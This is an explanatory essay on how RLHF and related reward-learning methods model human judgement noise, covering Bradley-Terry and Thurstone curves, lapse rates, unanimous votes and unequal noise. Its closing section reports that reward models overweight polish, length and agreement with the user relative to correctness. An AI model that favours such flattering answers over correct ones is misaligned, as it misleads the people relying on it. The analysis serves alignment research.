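# Assumptions about human noise in AI alignment: why they were chosen and what they cost

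## How a model of human noise turns judgements into scores

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Many of its practical methods learn what people want from human judgements. For example, people pick the better of two chatbot answers, and a program infers a score for any answer from thousands of these picks. People do not pick consistently, because they misread, tire, change their minds and disagree with one another. Inferring values from their choices therefore requires a noise model, which is a rule that gives the probability of each human response, assuming the person has certain values or beliefs. The usual noise models are simple and make the mathematics easy. How well they describe people matters because AI developers train systems to maximise the resulting scores.

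The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on human judgements to score AI outputs, then trains an AI system to get high scores from it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs this way, using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in three steps. First, they trained GPT-3 to imitate sample answers written by contractors. Next, they fitted a reward model to contractors' rankings of several answers to the same prompt. Finally, they used a reinforcement-learning algorithm to adjust the language model towards answers with high reward scores, with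 a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) drop the separate reward model, but Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, show that DPO's training objective still contains the same noise model.

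### From two answers to a probability

Picture one annotator, a person hired to judge AI outputs, with two answers A and B to the same question on screen. Each answer has a latent utility, an unobserved number for how good it is to the person judging it; write these numbers as $u_A$ and $u_B$. The annotator does not act on them directly. On this occasion A strikes the annotator as worth $u_A + \varepsilon_A$ and B as worth $u_B + \varepsilon_B$, where the two $\varepsilon$ terms are random errors: the noise. The annotator picks whichever looks better at that moment, so A wins with probability

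$$P(A \succ B) = P(u_A + \varepsilon_A > u_B + \varepsilon_B) = P(\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < u_A - u_B) = F(u_A - u_B).$$

Here $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$, so $F(d)$ is the probability that this difference is below $d$. $F$ is also called the link function because it turns a difference in latent utility into a probability of preferring one option. If the two errors are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, then $F(-d) = 1 - F(d)$ and $F(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so a rater is equally likely to prefer either of two equally good answers.

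The choice of error distribution settles the curve. Suppose each error is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The difference of two such errors is Gaussian with standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$, and

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative curve. This is the Thurstone model.

The logistic version needs a less familiar distribution, the Gumbel: a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, which arises as a limit when one takes the largest of many independent random quantities. Its cumulative distribution is $\exp(-e^{-\beta x})$, and a larger $\beta$ makes it narrower. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, set out the step from there. Write $w_A = e^{\beta u_A}$ and $w_B = e^{\beta u_B}$. The perceived worth of A then falls below $x$ with probability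 $\exp(-w_A e^{-\beta x})$, and likewise for B. To find how often A wins, take each value $x$ that A might have, multiply its density by the probability that B lies below it, and integrate:

$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \beta w_A e^{-\beta x}\, e^{-w_A e^{-\beta x}}\, e^{-w_B e^{-\beta x}}\, dx = \int_0^{\infty} w_A e^{-(w_A + w_B)t}\, dt = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B}.$$

The middle step substitutes $t = e^{-\beta x}$. Dividing top and bottom by $w_A$ gives

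$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(u_A - u_B)}} = \sigma\big(\beta(u_A - u_B)\big),$$

with $\sigma$ for the logistic curve. This is the Bradley-Terry model. Gumbel errors are enough to produce it, but they aren't the only way to get there: Hamilton and colleagues reach the same formula from exponential, Weibull and Fréchet distributions too, so a good fit to the formula is no proof of Gumbel errors in anyone's head.

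The number $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. It multiplies utility differences, so a higher $\beta$ means less noisy choices. At $\beta = 0$ the annotator picks either answer with equal probability, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of picking the better answer approaches 1. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a noise scale $\tau$, which is $1/\beta$, while Raheja and Pochhi use $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty on drifting from the starting model. The same rule is also called Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times its utility. With two options, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry model.

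Hamilton and colleagues note that the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models usually give very similar fits. Their curves differ at the extremes. If a one-unit gap in scores means a 75% win rate in both models, a 99% win rate requires a gap of about 4.2 units on Bradley-Terry's logistic curve but only 3.4 on Thurstone's Gaussian one.

### From probabilities to a reward model

Fitting a reward model means running this reasoning backwards. Let $r_\theta(x, y)$ be the score that a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ assigns to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. When an annotator picks the answer $y^w$ over $y^l$, the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability of that pick at $\sigma(r_\theta(x, y^w) - r_\theta(x, y^l))$. If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign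 turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^w) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^l)\big).$$

This negative log-likelihood is the Bradley-Terry loss. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model with it, treating the difference between two rewards as the log odds that a labeller prefers one answer to the other. Each recorded pick pushes the chosen answer's score up and the other's down, in proportion to one minus the probability the model had given that pick. A pick rated at 95% has a weight of 0.05, and one rated at 5% has a weight of 0.95, nineteen times as much. A careless click on the wrong answer in an easy pair therefore moves the scores more than a considered judgement on a hard pair.

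For a worked example, suppose that 75 of 100 votes go to A over B, and write $d$ for the gap $r_A - r_B$. The average loss is $-0.75 \log \sigma(d) - 0.25 \log(1 - \sigma(d))$. Its slope is $\sigma(d) - 0.75$, which reaches zero when $\sigma(d) = 0.75$, and inverting the curve gives

$$d = \log\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \log 3 \approx 1.10.$$

Under the Thurstone model, the same votes give a gap of 0.67, measured in standard deviations of the error difference. On the logistic scale, a 90% win rate means a gap of 2.20 and a 99% win rate means 4.60. If the vote is unanimous, the loss keeps falling as $d$ grows, so the fitted gap increases without limit unless something else constrains it.

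Nobody training a reward model has 100 votes on every pair, though. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public leaderboard that used the same formula to rank 130 language models. The leaderboard had more than 1.7 million paired votes, enough to estimate one score per model. In reward modelling, $N$ answers typically come with only $N/2$ comparisons, one for each pair. The network scores features of the text, so each vote also informs the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that the fitted score approaches the true one, up to an additive constant, if there is enough data, the true reward is smooth enough and the noise model is correct. With one vote per pair, the data never show the 75% in the example directly, so it has to be estimated, and the estimate depends partly on the assumed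 curve.

### What the scores leave open

Adding 5 to the utility of every answer does not change any choice probability, because $(u_A + 5) - (u_B + 5) = u_A - u_B$. No number of comparisons could reveal the change, so researchers pick the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the contractors' own sample answers had an average score of zero. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation.

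The unit of measurement is just as arbitrary, because utility enters the formula only as a multiple of $\beta$. An annotator with $\beta = 1$ and a utility gap of 1.10 picks A 75% of the time, and so does an annotator with $\beta = 2$ and a gap of 0.55. The first cares more and judges less steadily, but their votes look identical. A reward model therefore estimates the product $\beta u$. Statisticians call an unknown identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would settle its value, and here $\beta$ and $u$ are not separately identifiable. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves the matching result for a Gaussian model in which every answer has its own noise level. Multiplying all the utilities and all the standard deviations by the same positive number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The Bradley-Terry scale seems fixed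 only because users of the model set the size of the noise in advance, usually at one.

A 60% vote becomes a gap of 0.41 whether the two answers are nearly equal in quality or far apart but hard to judge. As Fang and colleagues point out, the standard model can register disagreement only by shrinking the gap. The scores also have no natural pass mark. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticizes Bradley-Terry reward models for producing scores that rank answers without showing whether any of them is good. Comparisons across topics are even less reliable. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two scores are meaningfully comparable only where similar training comparisons connect them, so if annotators only compare code with code and poems with poems, the votes provide no basis for comparing a program's score with a poem's.

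### Two readings of "noise"

The derivation does not specify where the errors come from. One possible source is inconsistency within a person, where the same annotator might pick the other answer if shown the same pair on another day. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing, which is a reason to expect such inconsistency.

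The randomness may instead come from differences between people. Each annotator would then pick the same way every time, and chance would enter only through which annotator receives the pair. Sun and colleagues describe this random draw of an annotator as the canonical interpretation in preference learning. In their version, each annotator's pick is determined by a common utility plus a personal bias, and the biases are distributed across the population so that they produce the logistic curve. They remark that the same model follows if the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random. Economists have long attributed the randomness to differences between people. In an Access Magazine article recalling the origins of discrete-choice analysis, Daniel McFadden derives choice probabilities from a distribution of tastes.

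The 75% vote for A could mean that every annotator leans towards A but wavers, picking it three times in four, or that three-quarters of annotators always pick A and a quarter always pick B. The formula gives the same fitted gap of 1.10 in both cases. Agreement statistics do not distinguish them either. The labellers in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, that figure would correspond to an 84% vote for the more popular answer, which could come from every labeller wavering or from a firm minority of 16%.

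Dong and colleagues keep the two sources apart. In their notation annotator $i$ has personal utilities $u_i$ and also wavers, and the pooled vote is the average of the individual probabilities:

$$\bar{p}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\!\left(\frac{u_i(A) - u_i(B)}{\tau}\right).$$

A standard reward model uses only $\bar{p}$, so it cannot distinguish annotators who waver from annotators who firmly disagree with each other. The distinction affects how the noise should be handled. Asking wavering annotators several times would reveal the answer they lean towards. But an annotator who firmly prefers B has made no error, and scoring A higher would override that preference. Data with one vote per pair cannot separate the two cases, so the same people would need to answer the same questions repeatedly.

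### Five assumptions in one formula

The standard model is $\sigma(\beta(u_A - u_B))$, with one $\beta$ and one set of utilities for everybody. Sources list its assumptions differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four (transitive preferences, a single scalar reward, dependence on the reward difference alone, and independence across pairs) and warns that real data often violate them. This section divides the assumptions slightly differently below, so that each can fail while the others hold.

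1. The shape of the curve. The link function is exactly logistic, or exactly Gaussian, so wrong picks become vanishingly rare as the gap widens. A lapse rate, the share of responses that people give at random however large the difference, would break this; Christiano and colleagues built in a rate of 10%, which caps the better clip's win rate at 95%.

2. Equal noise. The same $\beta$ applies to every annotator, every question and every pair. Annotators of unequal care would break this, and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) discusses models that give each one a separate multiplier on the gap: positive for a reliable annotator, zero for one whose picks carry no information, negative for one who systematically reverses them.

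3. Independence. The errors in one judgement have nothing to do with the errors in another. Collecting several comparisons from one sitting can break this: Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank up to nine answers at once, which yields 36 comparisons from a single reading, and their reward model overfitted in one pass when they shuffled such comparisons into the data as if they were separate.

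4. No bias. The errors on the two options have the same distribution and so favour neither side. A habit of picking the longer answer whatever its content would break this, because it is a systematic error, one that recurs in the same direction and does not shrink as judgements accumulate.

5. One shared scale. Each answer has a single utility, common to all annotators. Three equal groups who rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B would break this: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, and Dong and colleagues show that no set of scores can reproduce such a circle, since each win calls for a gap of 0.69 and the three gaps have to sum to zero.

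## Why the Gaussian and logistic curves became standard

Both of the usual link functions are much older than RLHF. Psychologists and statisticians developed them between 1927 and 1959 for tasks such as grading handwriting and rating chess players, and the people who trained the first reward models adopted them. They chose these curves mostly for convenience. The evidence for any one curve was weak, because several fitted the data about equally well.

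### Thurstone's five cases

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that people who compare the same two samples on different occasions do not always give the same answer. Each sample therefore produces a range of impressions, with a typical value $S$ and a spread $\sigma$. Let $x_{12}$ be the point on the standard Gaussian curve that corresponds to the share of judgements favouring sample 1. Then

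$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

The $S$ values are latent utilities, and $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions in one judgement. For example, a reader in a generous mood may overrate both samples.

Nobody can solve this equation in its general form. If every pair has its own $r$, each comparison adds one equation and one new unknown, so the unknowns always outnumber the equations. Thurstone therefore set out five cases, remarking that more assumptions make the equations simpler.

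- Case I: one person judges every pair many times, and $r$ is the same for all pairs. A solution needs at least five samples, which give ten equations for nine unknowns.
- Case II: a group of people replaces the single judge, and each member judges each pair once.
- Case III: $r$ is zero. Thurstone's stated reason was labour, since a long scale otherwise required an almost prohibitive amount of arithmetic.
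- Case IV: the spreads differ only a little, which makes the equation linear.
- Case V: all the spreads are equal, which leaves $S_1 - S_2 = 1.41\,x_{12}$, with the common spread as the unit.

The Thurstone model used in reward learning today is Case V, which drops the correlation between the two samples and the differences in their spread. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) proves that dropping the correlation doesn't change the predicted choices if it is the same for every pair, because a mood that raises both samples equally cancels out when they are compared. Differences in spread don't cancel out, however, and Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling". He expected Case IV to be the most useful.

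Thurstone's step to Case II also matters for AI because the votes come from many annotators. He thought it safe to assume that opinions across a group follow a Gaussian distribution unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices" about parts of what it was judging.

For a single judge, Thurstone defined the spacing of the scale as the one that makes the judge's impressions of a sample form a Gaussian curve. This definition can be tested, because a spacing that works for one sample should also work for neighbouring samples. Thurstone reported that the Gaussian agreed very closely with experimental data, while a flat, rectangular distribution led to gross discrepancies. He had no proof that the Gaussian was the best choice, and he suggested trying triangular and other shapes. He thought that settling the matter might be the most fundamental discovery yet in psychological measurement.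 Yellott judged that Thurstone chose the Gaussian "arbitrarily (but not thoughtlessly)". The Gumbel distribution, which would have given the logistic curve, was hardly known in 1927 and became prominent in statistics only the following year.

### The logistic curve in chess, psychology and economics

Ernst Zermelo published the logistic formula in 1928, in work on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, in a paper on ranking items from incomplete experiments, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model.

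The psychologist Duncan Luce reached it in 1959 from a rule about choice. Suppose a café's customers choose coffee 50% of the time, tea 30% and milk 20%. If the milk runs out, Luce's choice axiom requires the odds between coffee and tea to stay at 5 to 3, so coffee's share rises to 62.5%. In general, if $p_T(i)$ is the probability of choosing $i$ from a full menu $T$, the probability of choosing it from a shorter menu $S$ is

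$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}.$$

Each option $i$ therefore has a positive number $v_i$, and a person chooses it with probability $v_i$ divided by the sum of these numbers over all available options. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Luce argued, as Hamilton and colleagues recount, that people often narrow a menu to a shortlist and then choose from it, and that for a simple decision the shortlist should not affect the final probabilities. He expected the axiom to fail for complex choices, where the intermediate categories probably do matter. The axiom also makes an implausible prediction about near-duplicates. If customers split evenly between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, it implies that adding a second, identical cup of coffee raises coffee's share to two-thirds.

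Sun and colleagues write that chess rating researchers preferred the logistic curve to the Gaussian because it fit better and was mathematically convenient. Economists call the logistic version the logit model, and its convenience grows with the number of options. Calculating the probability that someone picks a given option out of fifty takes one sum and one division in the logistic model, while the Gaussian model generally requires an integral that has no simple formula.

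*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that fitting a reward model to pairwise votes is the same calculation as fitting an economist's binary logit by maximum likelihood. When Christiano and colleagues brought the logistic curve into deep reinforcement learning, they justified it by precedent, citing Bradley and Terry, presenting their formula as a special case of Luce's rule, and comparing rewards to chess ratings. None of the six modifications of their method that they tested used a different link function.

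### Arguments from principle

Hamilton recalls being asked at a conference, as a doctoral student, why anyone would choose Bradley-Terry over Thurstone, and muttering something about "analytic niceness and simplicity". Hamilton, Tawn and Firth later gave a better answer in a paper that collects more than a dozen derivations of Bradley-Terry. Statisticians find two of them most convincing.

One starts from win counts. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each. Now reverse all three results. Every option still has exactly one win. A statistician who wants the totals to contain everything the data reveal about the scores (in technical terms, to be a sufficient statistic) must give both records the same probability:

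$$p_{AB}\,p_{BC}\,p_{CA} = p_{BA}\,p_{CB}\,p_{AC}.$$

Here $p_{AB}$ is the probability that A beats B. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}} + \log\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}} = \log\frac{p_{AC}}{p_{CA}}.$$

Log odds therefore add up along a chain, as distances do along a line. Each log odds is the difference between two scores, and the logistic is the curve that turns that difference into a probability.

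The other derivation uses maximum entropy, a principle that picks the most uncertain probabilities consistent with a stated constraint. Here, each option's expected number of wins must equal its actual number, and the solution is again the logistic curve. This derivation is appealing because it assumes as little as possible beyond the win totals, though Luce doubted that the principle applied to human choice.

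These are good reasons for someone designing a league table. Their premises describe what a statistician would like a rating system to do and don't come from observing how people judge. Hamilton and colleagues also report a derivation that starts from psychology. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution approaches a Gaussian, which gives the Thurstone model. If it is the strongest of those stimuli, the usual limit is a Gumbel distribution, which gives Bradley-Terry. It is hard to see how anyone could check either assumption for a person comparing two chatbot answers.

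### What pairs cannot reveal and triples can

Noise models make predictions that votes could contradict. Suppose A beats B in 75% of votes and B beats C in 75%. Under the logistic curve the odds multiply, $3 \times 3 = 9$, so A should beat C 90% of the time. The Gaussian curve predicts 91.1%. Yellott also discusses a threshold model by the biologist Richard Dawkins, in which a chooser can pick an option only when a fluctuating level of excitation passes that option's threshold. This model predicts 87.5%. Even someone who knew the other two rates exactly would need about 2,800 votes between A and C to tell 90% from 91.1% by two standard errors. With predictions this close, it is unsurprising that all three models fitted Dawkins's extensive data from 1969 very well.

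Luce had already published a table showing that the logistic and Gaussian curves give almost identical predictions for pairs. Hamilton and colleagues cite a later paper, Hal Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992), for the similarity of the fits. The choice between the two curves seldom matters when ranking options from pairwise votes.

Yellott's own result concerns the errors behind the curve, assuming they are independent and share one distribution. The choice axiom holds for pairs only if the difference between two errors is logistic. Gumbel errors (Yellott calls the distribution "double exponential") meet this condition, but so do others. One known example has a formula that fills a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to build a theory of choice on it, but pairwise votes could never rule it out. Having people also choose the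 best of three would rule it out, because only Gumbel errors satisfy the axiom for both pairs and triples. Gaussian errors can be identified from pairs alone, because the difference between two independent errors is Gaussian only if the errors themselves are.

This matters for how AI developers collect data. A ranking of nine answers, such as those Ouyang and colleagues collected, shows which answer came first out of nine, which gives information about the noise that pairs don't. Their pipeline then split each ranking into pairs.

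Experiments with more than two possible responses can also separate theories that agree on pairs. In a 1978 experiment, two undergraduates sorted eight sounds into eight categories of loudness, first under neutral conditions and then with payoffs that biased their answers. A Thurstone model showed no significant misfit, while Luce's choice model departed substantially from the data, especially when there were payoffs. Luce's rule failed as an account of sorting into categories, but the result doesn't count against the logistic curve, because the Thurstone model was itself logistic.

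### Where the two curves part

The Gaussian and logistic curves fit similarly in the middle of the range. The table below shows the gap at which each curve gives other win rates, measured in units of the gap that gives a 75% win rate.

| Win rate | Logistic gap | Gaussian gap | Logistic relative to Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 2% smaller |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 | equal |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.90 | 5% larger |
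| 95% | 2.68 | 2.44 | 10% larger |
| 99% | 4.18 | 3.45 | 21% larger |
| 99.9% | 6.29 | 4.58 | 37% larger |

At a gap of five units, the logistic curve predicts about 41 wrong picks in 10,000, and the Gaussian predicts about 4.

A careless click on an obvious pair therefore has much more influence under the Thurstone loss than under the Bradley-Terry loss. A wrong pick has at most twice the influence of a pick on a tied pair under Bradley-Terry, whereas under Thurstone the ratio is about four and a half at a gap of five units and keeps growing as the gap widens. This is a practical reason to prefer the logistic curve wherever annotators sometimes misclick.

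Under the logistic curve too, a small error on a lopsided pair can greatly change a model's other predictions. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example with three options, in which the first beats the second 99% of the time and the second beats the third 2% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives the first a 67% chance of beating the third. If a trained model is off by about one percentage point on the 99% figure, its prediction for the first against the third falls to 50% (at 98.01%) or rises to 99.5% (at 99.99%).

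The choice of curve matters most for pairs where votes are close to unanimous. These are also the pairs where it is hardest to tell from data which curve is right, since telling 99% from 99.9% takes hundreds of votes on the same pair.

### The 10% allowance for random answers

With the 10% lapse rate that Christiano and colleagues built in, the formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(d),$$

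where $d$ is the gap in reward. Their stated reason was that human raters have a constant probability of error, which does not shrink to zero however large the difference becomes. This is a claim about people, and a plausible one. They counted the allowance among several changes that early experiments had found helpful, but the modifications they report testing do not include removing it, and they do not explain why the figure should be 10%.

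The allowance increases the score gap implied by a 90% win rate from 2.20 under the plain curve to $\log 17 = 2.83$, because $\sigma(d)$ must now equal $0.85/0.9$, or odds of 17 to 1. It also reduces the effect of misclicks. If the two options' scores are already 5 apart on the logistic scale, a vote for the worse one has a weight of 0.99 under the plain loss but only 0.11 with the allowance, because inattention can now explain the vote.

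Later pipelines mostly left out the assumption that people sometimes answer at random. Ouyang and colleagues trained on the plain logistic loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits the two-step method to Christiano and colleagues but states it without the random answers, and the textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also gives the plain version. Some simulations kept the idea. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for agents that learn from preferences, generates artificial teachers from the logistic model and then flips a fixed share of their answers. Flipping 5% is equivalent to answering 10% at random. *B-Pref* argues that earlier researchers had tested their methods on perfectly rational teachers, unlike real people.

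*From Approximation to Emergence* defends the plain Bradley-Terry model as a "local approximation to a complex feedback process" and says that using it does not imply that human values are literally logistic. That seems fair for pairs of similar quality. A local approximation would be expected to fail for pairs that are far apart in quality, and the 10% allowance was a correction for those pairs.

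### Unanimous votes and infinite gaps

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) object that the logistic curve never reaches 1, so fitting a unanimous vote requires an infinite gap between the two options' scores.

The consequences appear in the next stage of training, where the ideal result of maximising reward under the drift penalty has a closed form:

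$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. If A's reward is infinitely higher than B's, the trained model never gives answer B, however large $\lambda$ is.

True unanimity may be rare, but small samples often look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, three votes will all agree 52% of the time. Reward-model datasets usually have only one vote per pair, so nearly every preference in them looks certain.

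Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also question whether log odds are the right thing to maximise. On that scale, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, which is probably not what anyone wants from a chatbot. Their alternative, IPO, optimises the win probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty remains effective. They tested it against DPO on simple artificial problems.

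They also explain why standard RLHF suffers less from this than the theory suggests. In practice, developers stop a reward model from fitting its data perfectly, so the infinite gaps never appear. For example, Christiano and colleagues adjusted their regularisation (a penalty on large network weights) to keep the loss on held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection. Regularisation also makes the scores harder to interpret. When the vote on a pair is unanimous, those votes only push the gap upwards, so its size depends on the regularisation and on similar answers elsewhere in the data.

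Switching to the Gaussian curve would not help, because it also reaches 1 only at infinity. The 10% allowance would not help either. It caps the win rate at 95%, so 96 votes out of 100 would already require an infinite gap.

### Squared error as a Gaussian assumption

Some datasets contain ratings, say from 1 to 7, in place of comparisons. The usual way to fit a model to ratings is to minimise the squared difference between the rating and the prediction, and there is no link function in sight. A noise model is present all the same. Suppose a rating $z$ equals the true score $r$ plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation $s$. The negative log-likelihood of that rating is

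$$-\log p(z) = \frac{(z - r)^2}{2s^2} + \text{constant}.$$

If the errors are independent and Gaussian, with the same $s$ for every rating, minimising the total squared error gives the maximum likelihood estimate.

Squared error can be justified without assuming Gaussian noise. With enough data it recovers the average rating, whatever the shape of the errors, and the average is the right target if the errors have a mean of zero. The shape matters more when data are scarce or some raters are careless. If nine people rate an answer 6 and a tenth hits 1 by mistake, minimising squared error gives 5.5, while minimising absolute error, which corresponds to a distribution with heavier tails, gives 6. A bounded scale can also stop the errors from averaging zero, because on a scale that ends at 7, someone who thinks an answer deserves 7 can only err downwards.

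Christiano and colleagues found that on simulated robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than fitting scores by squared error, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better. The scores were the true rewards, with no human error, so the results are weak evidence on whether errors in human ratings are Gaussian. The researchers had chosen to collect comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores.

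### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues give the most direct argument for not worrying about the curve, which is that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Doubling every score, or changing the scores in any other way that preserves their order, leaves the pick unchanged, so a logistic curve of the wrong shape does no harm if the order still comes out right.

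They went further and dropped the Bradley-Terry loss. Their alternative ignores how the answers were paired. It labels each answer a winner or a loser, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and uses the classifier's log odds as the score. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and error rates from 5% to 38%. They simulated the annotators and treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth. They then measured how much the best of 500 answers improved according to that model's scores.

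The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, and their advantage grew as the share of wrong labels rose. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

The simulated annotators made mistakes according to a logistic curve, as Bradley-Terry assumes. A model with the correct curve still performed worse than one that did not use it, which supports the view that the curve does not determine performance. However, the runs did not test what happens when the curve is wrong. The order argument also assumes that annotators are right more often than wrong on every pair, and increasingly so as the gap widens. A shared bias towards longer answers would violate this assumption.

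Sun and colleagues claim that the order of the answers is enough for methods such as best-of-N, and their argument is sound for those methods. It does not extend to RLHF with a drift penalty, because the formula for the trained model contains $e^{r/\lambda}$, so the size of each reward gap also matters. The assumption about noise can therefore change how the system behaves even when the votes and the order stay the same. For example, if the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, $\lambda = 1$, and 90% of votes favor A, the plain logistic model gives a gap of 2.20, and the trained system chooses A over B 90% of the time. With the 10% allowance for random answers, the gap is 2.83 and the system chooses A 94% of the time.

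The sizes of the scores, not just their order, matter again whenever a system maximises an average over uncertain outcomes. A safe action that always scores 4 loses to a gamble with even chances of 0 and 10, which averages 5. If every score is replaced by its square root, the order of the scores stays the same, but the safe action wins by 2 to 1.58. Christiano and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. In the Atari tasks they could reduce each reward to little more than its sign, but they noted that this would not suit the simulated robots, which needed the relative sizes of the rewards to learn.

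## The assumption that every judgement is equally noisy

The standard model uses one inverse temperature β for all questions and annotators. It therefore predicts the same win rate for a given gap in latent utility whether the annotator is comparing two limericks or two proofs, and whether the annotator is a mathematician or someone guessing.

Under equal noise, error rates still depend on the gap in reward between the two answers. With β = 1, people pick the better answer 60% of the time when the gap is 0.4 and 90% of the time when it is 2.2. Close pairs are harder to judge, and Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, think the model probably succeeds in practice because it captures this. The assumption fails only when people pick the better answer at different rates for two pairs with the same gap.

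### How unequal noise reverses a ranking

Suppose annotators compare answers A and B with a reference answer, but not with each other. A is much better than the reference, but its advantage is hard to see. B is only slightly better than the reference, but its advantage is easy to see.

| Answer | True lead over reference | β | Win rate | Score fitted with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 1 |
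| B | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2 |

The win rates come from σ(0.5 × 2) and σ(2 × 1). A reward model that assumes β = 1 for both takes the products 1 and 2 as utilities and ranks B above A. More votes would only make the wrong scores more precise. The fit would also look perfect, because scores of 1 and 2 reproduce both win rates.

The order flips here because the βs differ by a factor of four, while the true leads differ by only a factor of two. If the βs had differed by less than a factor of two, the scores would still have been the wrong size but in the right order.

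Comparing A and B directly doesn't always help. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, constructs a case with three items in which the majority is right about every pair but the Bradley-Terry fit gets the ranking wrong. The same thing happens here if A against B is even harder to judge, with β = 0.25, so that A wins 56% of those votes. With 100 votes on each pair, A gets 73 + 56 = 129 wins and B gets 88 + 44 = 132. Bradley-Terry ranks options by total wins when every pair gets the same number of votes, so B comes first.

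This time the data do show a sign of the problem. On the logistic scale, B leads the reference by more than A does, so A should lose to B, but A wins. Xing found inconsistencies of this kind, larger than sampling error would explain, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare language models. Unequal noise would produce these inconsistencies, but so would groups of voters with different preferences.

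### When polish is easier to judge than correctness

A pair with a near-even vote may be what Xing calls "hard because close" or "hard because hidden", and the standard model gives both kinds a small gap.

The confusion matters because some qualities are much quicker to check than others. Annotators can see fluency, length and formatting at a glance, while a subtle factual error may take half an hour to find. If A corrects such an error and B merely reads better, the reward model will give polish too much weight, even though the annotators value correctness more and most of their votes are right. With a drift penalty of λ = 1 and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, a system trained on the true utilities would choose A 73% of the time, but one trained on the fitted scores would choose it only 27% of the time.

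*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, reports that reward models often put too much weight on length and agreement with the user and too little on factual correctness, and attributes this to unreliable annotators. Unequal noise could be part of the reason, but annotators could also simply prefer long answers, which would distort the scores even if every question were equally easy.

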